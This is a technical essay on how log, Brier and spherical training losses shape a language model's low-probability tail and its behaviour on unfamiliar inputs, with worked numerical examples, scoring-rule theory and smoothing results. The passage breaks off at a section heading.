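# How the choice of training loss shapes a generative model's tail behavior on unfamiliar inputs

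## Training losses, probability tails and unfamiliar inputs

A generative language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. During training, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted what came next in the example texts. Almost all language models use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Other losses treat unlikely continuations differently.

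The tail consists of the continuations to which a model assigns very low probability. Any one context has thousands of them, and each hardly matters alone, but together they determine how often the model writes nonsense and whether it can ever produce a rare but correct answer. They matter most on inputs that the training data barely cover.

### From a context to a text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Most models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time, taking account of everything before it. For a given context the network computes one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

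p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), with the sum running over every token u.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. Exponentiating the logits gives 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035. A sampler draws a token with these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the network then computes probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this product.

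Many samplers first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. The third token's probability falls to 0.002 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 0.12 at temperature 2. It never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive, as *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) points out. Ji and colleagues reach the same conclusion differently. Softmax is the distribution that maximizes the expected logit plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of spread, and the slope of that bonus becomes infinite as any probability approaches zero. Replacing the entropy bonus with a quadratic penalty makes exact zeros possible and gives sparsemax, the alternative proposed in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016). With a penalty weight of 2, the same three logits yield probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0.

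Rounding aside, an ordinary softmax model gives every token a nonzero probability, and these small probabilities add up. If a model gives one part in a million to each of 40,000 absurd tokens, they hold 4% of the probability at that step. Even if absurd tokens together hold only 0.1% at each step, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

### Grading a predicted distribution

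Suppose it rains on 70% of days with a certain kind of morning sky, and a forecaster has to state a probability of rain. A scoring rule is a formula that grades the stated distribution once the outcome is in. Under log loss, a forecast of 0.7 costs 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. (Conventions differ on the sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties. For a loss, lower is better.)

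A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the prediction equals the true distribution. Log loss is strictly proper. If an event's true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.611, a forecast of 0.9 has an average of 0.765, and no forecast has a lower average than 0.7 does. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, is also strictly proper, and its averages for the same two forecasts are 0.42 and 0.50.

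Under an improper rule, the forecast with the best expected score can differ from the true probability. The linear score, for example, is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 1.0 scores 0.70. Ordinary accuracy, or the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both name rain as the likelier outcome and get the same score.

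A local score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Local and non-local scores can be told apart only when there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose it rains, and two forecasters had each given rain a probability of 0.5. The first gave the remaining 0.5 to snow, and the second split it evenly between snow and sun. Log loss is 0.69 for both. The Brier score is 0.50 for the first and 0.375 for the second, so it is not local. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by the statistician José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every score that is both proper and local is a version of the log score.

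This result largely explains why log loss dominates. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^T possible texts of length T, and a non-local score on whole texts would need a sum over all of them. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoided this sum by scoring one token at a time. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses strictly proper rules other than log loss because its model outputs continuous vectors, whose likelihood is intractable.

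KL divergence is the average log of the ratio between the probabilities two distributions assign, with the average taken under the first distribution. For a truth of 70/30 and a forecast of 90/10, it is 0.154, which is the gap between the two average log losses above. In general, expected log loss equals the entropy of the truth plus the KL divergence from truth to model, an identity that *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) writes out. Training cannot change the entropy of the truth, so lowering expected log loss is the same as lowering this divergence.

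A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

### Two errors in the tail

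Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, report that after the prompt "My name", GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, gives the next word "is" a probability of 0.96. That leaves 0.04 for all other words. Some of them would be good English, such as "was", or "isn" as the start of "My name isn't important", but most, like "volcano", don't fit.

Implausible mass is the total probability on "volcano" and the thousands of words like it, which the true source would not produce here. Omission is giving almost no probability to something the source does sometimes produce, such as "isn". A model can commit both errors at once by putting nearly all of the remaining 0.04 on implausible words. A remedy for one error can worsen the other, since deleting every word except "is" removes the good alternatives along with the implausible words. Hewitt and colleagues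 therefore give the two errors separate terms, with separate weights, in their measure of how well a sampler cuts off the tail. In practice the two errors are hard to tell apart, because a word's true probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, and even "volcano" might follow "My name" in a poem somewhere.

Measuring either error directly is hard because nobody knows the true distribution of English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used an artificial language whose distribution they did know. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 1.5 million real sentences, treated its distribution as the true one, and trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it. The new models gave too little probability to unseen sentences from the language, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. They gave too much to sentences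 that the researchers had corrupted by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and substituting tokens. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off. The models were small by current standards, though the task was arguably easier than modelling real English because the learner and the source were the same kind of network.

A much more recent system makes a similar pair of errors. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, studied ELF, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing token by token. The largest version of ELF used common words at almost exactly the human rate, but it used the rarest words at 0.30 times the human rate and produced non-words at about twice the human rate.

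### What makes an input unfamiliar

An unfamiliar input is a context that is rare in the training data or unlike anything in it. Language has endless examples. LeBrun and colleagues give a sentence about a park pond filled with Diet Coke, which has probably never occurred in any sample of English. That sentence and a string of garbled half-words both have a count of zero in the data, but the sentence is far more probable, and a model can learn this only by generalizing from other sentences.

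The missing mass is the probability that the next example did not appear in the training sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the standard Good–Turing estimate of it, which is the share of training examples that occur exactly once. If a fifth of the training examples occur exactly once, about a fifth of future examples will be new.

An input can look ordinary to a person and still be unfamiliar to a model. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the text "natural language processin". The model gave "g" a probability of 0.002. In its training data "processing" was always a single token, so the pieces "process" and "in" were evidence that the word was *not* "processing". The same problem occurs with natural prompts. In Chinese, up to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer.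 When Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and ended the prompt at one of these boundaries, the correct next token typically got about a thousandth of the probability it got when the prompt ended on a token boundary. Larger models did no better, and often did worse.

A model can also create its own unfamiliar inputs. When it samples an implausible token, it has to generate everything after that token in a context that the training data did not cover. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, mixed with a little uniform noise. Once the sampler draws a word from the noise, the model has never seen the resulting four-word history, so the next prediction is also mostly noise and the text collapses into gibberish.

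### The optimum that strictly proper losses share

The expected value of a strictly proper loss is lowest only when the model's distribution p equals the true distribution q. Shao and colleagues apply this to text by treating the total loss as a sum over contexts, where each term is lowest when the model's next-token distribution is the true one. The product of these true next-token distributions is the true distribution over texts. The log, Brier and spherical losses therefore all produce the same distribution, including its tail, if there is unlimited data, the model can represent the true distribution, and the optimizer finds the minimum. If two strictly proper losses give different tails, then the data, model capacity or optimization was insufficient.

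The guarantee covers only contexts that the data source produces. In Waghmare and Ziegel's version of the theorem, the prediction has to match the truth "almost surely" over those contexts. If an unfamiliar input is one the source never produces, the model's prediction for it has no effect on the expected loss. That prediction depends instead on the model's architecture and the path that training took.

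If a model could set its prediction for each context freely, every strictly proper loss would drive it to the observed frequencies, even with little data. Real models share parameters across contexts, and training usually stops well before they have memorized the data, so the choice of loss matters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores have different regularizing effects in finite samples.

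When a model cannot represent the true distribution, different losses can produce different fits even with infinite data. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, but the model can only represent distributions in which each outcome's probability is the same fraction of the one before. The best fit under log loss gives the third outcome a probability of 0.016, about two and a half times the 0.0065 it gets under the Brier score, although both losses are strictly proper. A proper loss also doesn't guarantee calibration when the model cannot match the true distribution, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) warns that forecasts that look calibrated overall may not be calibrated for extreme events.

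Optimization matters because some losses are nearly flat around their minimum. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 labels, where the target probability is 0.901 for one label and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that puts all its probability on the first label misses a tail that holds almost 10% of the target probability, and its log loss is infinite. Under the spherical score, where higher is better, the same model scores 0.9010 and a perfect model scores 0.9011, so an optimizer can easily stop before closing that gap.

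None of these protections apply to a loss that is not strictly proper, such as squared error. Squared error is lowest at the average, so it cannot distinguish two distributions with the same average. One part of the ELF network predicts word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) under squared error, and another predicts words under log loss. Yang and Pan fed both parts the same noisy text. The squared-error part was wrong 1.0 to 1.9 times as often as the log-loss part on common words, and 2 to 2.9 times as often on the rarest words. The two parts share most of their components, and Yang and Pan regard the training objective as the main difference between them.

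### The decisions, in order

Someone building a model first has to choose a loss, and it helps to ask which of the three shortfalls the model will suffer from and how the loss affects the tail in that case. Someone given a finished model starts by checking the tail, and the usual averages are not enough for that. The standard measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. When Yang and Pan gave the smallest ELF more sampling steps, its output's perplexity under GPT-2 improved from 44.5 to 19.0, but repetition of four-token runs rose twelvefold.

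The next choice is how to sample, which can matter as much as training. Yang and Pan changed only the rule for picking tokens and moved a single GPT-2 model from no rare words to 1.27 times the human rate. The last choice is how far to limit later optimization, since picking the best of many samples or training for reward can turn a small probability of implausible outputs into a large share of what users see.

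## Comparing what the log, Brier and spherical scores charge for tail errors

Strictly proper losses agree on the best prediction, but they rank imperfect predictions differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. To compare the scores on tail errors, one can take a model with a known error and compute its shortfall, which is its expected loss minus that of the true distribution.

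### Formulas and shortfalls

In the table below, p is the model's distribution, q is the true distribution, and i is the token that came next. The sums run over every token j, and ‖p‖ is the square root of Σ p(j)². All three formulas are written as losses.

| Score | Loss when token i occurs | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln p(i) | Σ q(j) ln(q(j)/p(j)) |
| Brier | 1 − 2p(i) + Σ p(j)² | Σ (p(j) − q(j))² |
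| Spherical | −p(i)/‖p‖ | ‖q‖ − Σ p(j)q(j)/‖p‖ |

A distribution can be treated as a vector with one component per token. The Brier shortfall is the squared distance between the model's vector and the true vector, q. The spherical shortfall is ‖q‖ times one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so the length of the model's vector doesn't affect it. The log shortfall is the KL divergence, which sums only over tokens with nonzero true probability.

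### Two flawed models of the same truth

Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, and in some context the true source produces token A 99% of the time, token B 1% of the time, and no other token.

Model X keeps A and B in the right proportion but spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the other 9,998 tokens, so it gives A 0.9801, B 0.0099 and each of the others about one in a million. Model Y gives A all of its probability. Both models misplace exactly 1% of their probability, X by putting it on implausible tokens and Y by omitting B. The table also includes a version of X that puts the misplaced 1% on a single wrong token.

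| Model | Log (nats) | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, stray 1% scattered over 9,998 tokens | 0.01005 | 0.000098 | 0.000000005 |
| X, stray 1% on one token | 0.01005 | 0.000198 | 0.000052 |
| Y, B omitted | infinite | 0.000200 | 0.000051 |

(A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.)

The log column is the easiest to check. X gives both A and B 0.99 times their true probability, so whichever appears, X's loss is ln(1/0.99) = 0.01005 higher than the true distribution's. B sometimes appears, and Y's loss is then infinite.

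Under the Brier score, nearly all of X's penalty comes from A, whose probability is 0.0099 too low. That error squared is 0.000098, and the 9,998 stray probabilities together add only a hundred-millionth. Y is off by 0.01 on both A and B, and each error adds 0.0001 to its penalty.

The spherical score barely penalizes X. Its 9,998 stray components all point along different axes, so their combined length is only 0.0001, and they barely turn the model's probability vector away from the true one. If the stray 1% goes to one token instead, that component has length 0.01, and the spherical penalty rises about ten-thousandfold. The Brier penalty doubles. The log penalty stays the same because the model still gives A and B the same probabilities.

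The log score is local, so it doesn't depend on where the implausible mass goes. That isn't obviously a fault, because a sampler drawing directly from either version of X writes a wrong token once in a hundred draws. But when the stray 1% is all on one token, that token and B, which has 0.99%, can't be told apart by probability, whereas when it is scattered, every wrong token is about ten thousand times less likely than B.

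### Are the columns comparable?

In the table, log loss penalizes scattered implausible mass a hundred times as much as the Brier score does. That ratio depends on how the scores are scaled, which is arbitrary because multiplying a proper score by a positive constant leaves its ranking of models unchanged. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, suggests rescaling each score so that certainty in the right answer earns 1 and an even spread over all the options earns 0. With 10,000 tokens, this divides the log penalty by 9.21 and hardly changes the other two. After rescaling, log loss still penalizes the scattered version of X about eleven times as much as the Brier score does.

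Someone could choose another scale and reverse the order for this particular model. No choice of scale can reverse it for all amounts of stray mass, though, and the algebra shows why. Let the model be p = (1 − ε)q + εu, where ε is the stray mass and u is its distribution over tokens that the truth never produces. The shortfalls are then:

- log: −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε
- Brier: ε²(‖q‖² + ‖u‖²)
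- spherical: close to ε²‖u‖²/(2‖q‖)

If the stray mass is spread evenly over m tokens, ‖u‖² is 1/m. The log penalty is first-order in ε and the Brier and spherical penalties are second-order, so cutting the stray mass from 1% to 0.1% reduces the log penalty by a factor of ten and the other two by a factor of a hundred. As the stray mass shrinks, removing more of it improves the Brier and spherical scores less and less, while the improvement in log loss stays close to one nat per unit of mass removed.

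The first-order result assumes that the stray tokens have a true probability of exactly zero, which is hard to defend for natural language. If every token has some true probability, all three shortfalls are second-order when the model is close enough to the truth. In Waghmare and Ziegel's local forms, the Brier shortfall is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared errors, and the log shortfall is the same sum with each squared error divided by that token's true probability. If a token's true probability is one in a billion, the log shortfall is first-order again for practical purposes once the model's excess is much larger than one in a billion. The first-order result therefore holds for any token whose true probability is far below the probability the model gives it.

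Even a first-order penalty shrinks to zero as the stray probability mass does, so a good average score can't guarantee that a model's tail is accurate, whichever score is used. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that, for forecasts of real-valued quantities, any proper scoring rule can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour.

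### How fast omission becomes expensive

Y's log shortfall is infinite only because it gives B a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. Suppose Y gives B one in a million instead. Its log shortfall is then 0.082 nats, about eight times X's, and each further tenfold cut in B's probability adds another 0.023. The shortfall has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, and B's probability would have to fall to about 10⁻⁴⁶ before it reached one nat. The Brier penalty for dropping B cannot exceed 0.0002.

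Real tails have many rare tokens instead of one, and this changes the comparison more than the infinity does. Suppose B is replaced with 1,000 tokens that each have a true probability of one in 100,000, so they still total 1%. If a model cuts them all by a factor of 10,000, its log shortfall is again 0.082, because log loss depends on the ratios of true to model probability and on the tail's total probability. If a model drops them completely, the Brier penalty is 0.0001, half of what it was for B, and almost all of it comes from the excess probability on A. The spherical penalty falls a thousandfold, to 0.00000005. Only log loss penalizes losing a finely divided tail as much as losing one token of the same total probability.

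### What survives of the charge against log loss

Log loss penalizes omission without limit, and it also penalizes small amounts of implausible mass more than the Brier or spherical score does. A common complaint is that log loss makes models write nonsense because it penalizes omission without limit and implausible mass only lightly, but the claim about implausible mass is wrong as stated.

A better version of the complaint is about how much scattered mass it takes to incur the same penalty as losing B. This comparison is within a single score, so the choice of scale doesn't matter. Under the Brier score, the amount is 1.4%, even if the model drops B completely. Under log loss, it is 7.9% if B's probability has fallen to one in a million and 20% if it has fallen to one in a trillion, and it approaches 100% as B's probability approaches zero. So when a model can't get everything right, perhaps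 because its family of distributions is too limited, it may lower its log loss by putting a good deal of probability on nonsense to keep rare true tokens away from zero. The Brier score caps this trade-off. This part of the complaint is valid, as is the objection that log loss doesn't depend on where the nonsense is.

Not every bounded score solves this problem. Under the spherical score, scattering 50% of the probability mass lowers the expected score as much as losing B. A model that spreads half its probability evenly across the vocabulary, and keeps A and B in proportion with the other half, has an expected spherical score of 0.9900. Model Y, which writes no nonsense but misses a token that appears once in a hundred, has the same score. If the stray mass sits on a single token, the break-even amount drops to about 1% under both the Brier and the spherical scores. The spherical score penalizes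 concentrated errors heavily but diffuse ones very little, and a large vocabulary leaves plenty of room for diffuse errors.

None of the three scores ranks Y above the scattered version of X. The spherical score ranks Y slightly above the version with one wrong token, while the log and Brier scores rank Y below it.

### The families in between

The Brier and spherical scores are each one member of a family with an adjustable exponent α, which can be any number above 1. Shao and colleagues give both families as rewards, so higher is better:

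- power score: α p(i)^(α−1) − (α − 1) Σ p(j)^α
- pseudo-spherical score: p(i)^(α−1) / (Σ p(j)^α)^((α−1)/α)

At α = 2, the power score is the Brier score, apart from the sign and a constant, and the pseudo-spherical score is the spherical score. All scores in both families are strictly proper and non-local.

Log loss is the limit of both the power score and the pseudo-spherical score as α approaches 1. Gneiting and Raftery show this for the pseudo-spherical score by subtracting 1 from it and dividing by α − 1, and the same steps work for the power score.

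Changing α changes the penalty for both errors. Under the power score, a stray token with probability ε and no true probability adds a penalty of (α − 1)ε^α, on top of a second-order penalty for the mass that the true tokens have lost. At α = 1.5, the penalty is 0.000042 for the scattered version of X, 0.00054 for the version with one wrong token, and 0.00104 for Y. Putting implausible mass on one token is then penalized about half as much as omitting B, whereas the Brier score penalizes the two almost equally. Raising α above 2 reduces the penalty for small stray probabilities further. The penalty for omission is finite at every α above 1 and infinite only at the limit, α = 1.

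### Why only the log score is proper and local

Shao and colleagues state the uniqueness theorem for a finite set of outcomes: a proper local score must have the form a·ln p(i) + b(i), where a is a constant and b(i) doesn't depend on the forecast.

The main step of the proof is short if the score is the same smooth function f for every token. The expected score is Σ q(j) f(p(j)), and propriety requires p = q to maximize it. At a maximum, moving a little probability from one token to another can't change the expected score to first order, so q(1)f′(q(1)) must equal q(2)f′(q(2)). With three or more tokens, q(1) can vary while q(2) stays fixed, because the third token takes up the difference. So x·f′(x) must be the same for every x, which means f must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With two outcomes, the argument fails because q(2) is always 1 − q(1), and many other scores of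 this form are proper, including the Brier score.

The theorem is usually named after Bernardo (*Expected Information as Expected Utility*, 1979), but Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version in 1966. They assumed that the score was differentiable, as the sketch above does. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) shows that this assumption is unnecessary.

Bernardo also argued that locality is desirable because a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they placed on the truth, or very close to it. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have wanted a score that gives some credit for a near miss. The theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement, but it does reveal a drawback of locality. The two versions of X agree on the probability of A and on the probability of B, so log loss can't distinguish them on any text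 the true source could write.

The total variation distance, which measures how much probability a model misplaces, is 1% for all three models in the table. It is a φ-divergence, and according to Waghmare and Ziegel, the KL divergence is the only φ-divergence that comes from a proper score. Anyone who trains with a proper score must therefore weigh the errors in some other way.

### Selten's objection and the replies

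In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score is hypersensitive to small probabilities. In the example, if Y lowers its probability for B from one in a million to one in a billion, it moves less than a millionth of its total probability, but its expected log loss rises by 0.069 nats. That increase is nearly seven times the loss X incurs for putting 1% of its probability on nonsense.

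Selten proposed a requirement he called neutrality: a forecast of p when q is true should fall short by the same amount as a forecast of q when p is true. Log loss violates this. If the truth is 99% A and 1% B, a forecast of 100% A has an infinite shortfall, but if the truth and forecast are swapped, the shortfall is 0.01005. The Brier shortfall is 0.0002 in both cases, and the two spherical shortfalls are close but not equal. Bickel reports that Selten proved the Brier score is the only one of its kind to satisfy neutrality.

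Waghmare and Ziegel's broader result is that, under mild conditions, the proper scores with a symmetric shortfall are exactly the kernel scores, which are built from a table of distances between outcomes. The Brier score results when every pair of different outcomes is equally far apart. A different table could make "volcano" a worse error than "was", which neither log loss nor the Brier score can do. So neutrality leads to the Brier score only if one also requires all tokens to be treated alike.

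It is not clear why anyone should want neutrality, because the two forecasts above make different mistakes. A single observation refutes the forecast that rules out something that happens, while evidence builds up only gradually against the one that allows for something that never happens. A similar dispute preceded Selten's paper. Friedman argued that a score should reward forecasts for being close to the assessor's true beliefs under some measure of distance, and he proved that the Brier and spherical scores do. Nau replied that this requirement adds only a kind of transitivity among distributions, which is hard to justify.

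A more positive defence of log loss comes from statistics. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the difference between two models' total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other. Suppose we compare X with the softened Y, which gives B a probability of one in a million, on a typical run of 100 tokens containing 99 As and one B. Each A favours Y by a factor of 1.02, and together they favour it by about 7. The single B favours X by 9,900, so overall the data favour X by about 1,350 to 1. On this view, the evidence justifies the heavy penalty. This is a good defence if the goal is to decide which model to believe, though Selten could reply that a model can be almost certainly false and still be good enough to use.

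Bickel's case for the log score rests on fairness. Under a non-local score, which depends on how probability is spread over the wrong answers, a forecaster can give the right answer a lower probability than another forecaster does and still get a better grade. With four possible answers, putting 0.60 on the right one and 0.40 on a single wrong one earns the same Brier score as putting 0.51 on the right one and dividing the rest evenly. Bickel examined five years of results from a Stanford exam, scored by the log rule, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four answers per question. Had the instructor used the Brier score, a student could typically have put 0.06 less probability on the right answer than a classmate and still matched or beaten the classmate's grade. Under the spherical score, the typical gap would have been 0.10. On one question, such a mismatch would have involved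 more than a quarter of the class. Total exam rankings would hardly have changed, with rank correlations above 0.99. This unfairness matters a good deal to an examiner but very little to someone training a model, who may want the loss to depend on how probability is spread over the wrong answers.

A result by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery present for events with two outcomes, gives the most useful way to judge Selten's objection. In this setting, each person acts on a forecast if the probability passes a threshold, which depends on how harmful the two possible mistakes are to that person. Under some technical conditions, a proper score adds up the loss from bad decisions over all thresholds, and scores differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights them all equally. Log loss gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at one half, 101 at one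 in a hundred and about a million at one in a million.

Log loss is therefore hypersensitive only if nobody will ever act on such small probabilities. That is usually a safe assumption for a weather forecast, but for a language model it depends on how the model is used. Someone who reads one answer will almost never notice whether a continuation had a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. But someone who searches millions of samples for the best one may well find a continuation with a probability of one in a million, and will probably miss it if the probability is one in a billion.

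## Why sparse data make a model spread its probability

A model trained on sparse data can put probability on nonsense for four reasons. The data may be too limited to determine which unseen words are possible. They may also be consistent with several kinds of source. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may end before the model has fitted the tail. Log loss is clearly at fault only when the model cannot represent the true distribution, but its critics tend not to distinguish between the four reasons.

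### Words the data have not shown

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words, and a context occurs 20 times in the training data. Two words follow it ten times each, and the other 998 never do. Raw counts give those 998 words no probability. Add-one smoothing, which goes back to Laplace, adds one to every word's count, so the unseen words together get 998/1,020, or 97.8%, of the probability. Adding 0.01 instead gives them about 33%.

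The right size for this reserve depends on how often new words appear. Suppose they appear 5% of the time, and the model cannot tell one unseen word from another, so it must spread its reserve evenly among them. If the two seen words are in the right proportion, a reserve of exactly 5% minimizes the expected log, Brier and spherical losses. These losses treat all words alike, so the model's loss is the same whichever unseen word appears. Its expected loss would therefore not change if the source also spread its 5% evenly. A forecast with a 5% reserve would then match the source exactly, so it has the lowest expected loss under any strictly proper score that treats words alike.

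Now suppose that only 5 of the 998 unseen words are plausible. Spreading a 5% reserve evenly then puts 4.97% on words the source never produces. Changing the loss wouldn't remove this misplaced probability, because the model lacks information about which five words are possible. Log loss does reward learning this more than the Brier score does. If the five are equally likely, a model that identifies them improves its expected log loss by 0.265 nats and its Brier score by only 0.0005. With Bickel's rescaling, the log improvement is still about 77 times as large.

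Neural networks get some of this information from similarities between words. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen "house" in some context and infers that "home" could appear there too. Statisticians have begun to study the same idea formally. *Distribution Estimation with Side Information* (2026) begins by objecting that counts don't capture what words mean, and *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses word embeddings to improve the estimates.

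The best reserve is the same for each loss, but the penalty for choosing a different one varies. The table gives the extra expected loss, compared with a 5% reserve, when the two seen words are equally common.

| Rule | Probability on unseen words | Extra log loss (nats) | Extra Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 97.8% | 3.45 | 0.43 |
| Add 0.01 | 33% | 0.24 | 0.040 |
| Fixed reserve | 9% | 0.011 | 0.0008 |
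| Fixed reserve | 1% | 0.041 | 0.0008 |
| Raw counts | 0% | infinite | 0.0013 |

Under log loss, reserving four percentage points too little probability for new words increases the loss nearly four times as much as reserving four points too much. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally and, unlike log loss, ranks raw counts well above add-0.01. Whether log loss pushes a model to over-reserve for safety depends on how the designer handles uncertainty about the true rate of new words.

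One approach is to pick the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case loss over every possible source. For KL divergence with K words and n observations, the smallest achievable worst case is about (K − 1)/2n when data are plentiful. This is a 2004 result by Braess and Sauer, which *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) restates. Add-one smoothing comes within a factor of two of this minimum. The rule that attains the minimum adds an amount that varies slightly with the word's count, and *Doubly-Competitive Distribution Estimation* describes it as a variant of adding three-quarters. For squared error, which is the Brier shortfall, raw counts already have a worst case of order 1/n. *On Learning Distributions from their Samples* (Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2015) determines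 the smallest possible worst case, and the optimal rule adds √n/K to each count.

With 1,000 words and 10,000 observations, the KL rule adds about 750 imaginary observations, or 7% of the total. The squared-error rule adds 100, or 1%. So a designer who wants protection against every possible source smooths more under log loss, at least when the vocabulary is large relative to the data. With this vocabulary, the squared-error rule adds more beyond about 560,000 observations, because its total grows with √n while the KL rule's stays fixed.

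Raw counts do worse under KL divergence than under milder measures because of rare words. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that this gap disappears if every word's true probability is at least 32 ln(K/δ)/n, where K is the number of words, n is the number of observations and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 1,000 words, a million observations and a 5% chance of failure, that threshold is about 0.0003. Few contexts in natural language come close to meeting this condition.

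Smoothing rules designed for the worst case can work poorly on ordinary language. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, gives a bound on add-one smoothing that comes to 3.88 nats for 20 observations and 1,000 words. The bound is exact when the source always produces the same word and add-one smoothing gives that word a probability of 2%. *Doubly-Competitive Distribution Estimation* suggests that add-constant rules disappoint in practice because real distributions, such as power laws, are simpler than the worst case.

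Mourtada therefore bases the amount on the data, adding to each count the number of distinct words seen divided by the vocabulary size. In the example, this adds 0.002 to each count and reserves 9.1% of the probability for unseen words. The rule reserves more when many different words have already followed a context. A guarantee with very high confidence requires adding more to each count.

Even a good rule has extra KL error because it doesn't know which words are possible. If a source uses only s of the d words, the smallest worst-case KL divergence that any rule can achieve from n samples is of order s·ln(ed/s)/n. The squared Hellinger distance, which adds up squared differences between the square roots of probabilities, has a worst case of order s/n even for raw counts. The extra factor in the KL result, ln(ed/s), is about 6 for 7 possible words out of 1,000. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion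 Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) extends the KL result to whole sequences and shows that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so the logarithmic factor grows about linearly.

### Hedging between explanations

A designer can also average over the possibilities instead of guarding against the worst one. Suppose a model is learning to imitate a human demonstrator, and the evidence supports 99% confidence that the demonstrator never does X and 1% confidence that they do X half the time. Under any strictly proper score, the best forecast for the next action gives X a probability of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

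A forecast's expected loss is the average of its losses on the possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. If the true distribution is uncertain, averaging the expected loss over the candidate distributions averages these weights. The forecaster therefore faces the same problem as one who knows that the true distribution is the average of the candidates, called the posterior mean. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast is the posterior mean. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* uses the log-loss version of this result, in which the expected KL divergence, given the data, is a constant plus the KL divergence from the posterior mean to the forecast.

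Despite the lopsided penalties in the table, log loss adds no safety margin for a designer who averages over the possible rates of new words. If new words appear either 1% or 9% of the time, and both rates are equally likely, the best reserve is 5% under both log loss and the Brier score. Add-one smoothing is also a posterior mean, as Mourtada notes, for someone who starts out considering every distribution over the vocabulary equally likely. Its 97.8% reserve comes from that starting belief, which hardly anyone holds about English.

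The hedged forecast matches neither hypothesis. If the demonstrator never does X, the whole 0.5% is implausible mass, and if they do X half the time, 0.5% is a hundred times too low. The losses differ only in how strongly they discourage rounding the forecast down. Cutting the forecast for X to one in a million raises expected log loss by 0.038 nats, while cutting it to zero raises the Brier loss by 0.00005. The second penalty might well be too small to affect an optimizer working with limited precision.

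How much harm the hedge does over a long run depends on whether the model takes its earlier actions into account. If it gives X a probability of 0.5% at each of 1,000 steps, regardless of its earlier actions, X has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once. If it updates correctly, ten actions without X reduce the probability of X at the next step to about five in a million, and the chance that X ever appears during the run is below 1%. But once X has appeared, only the second hypothesis remains possible, and the probability of another X at each step rises to 50%. Imitators that average over all computable hypotheses, following Solomonoff's theory of induction, spread their probability in the same way over far more hypotheses.

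### When no available model fits

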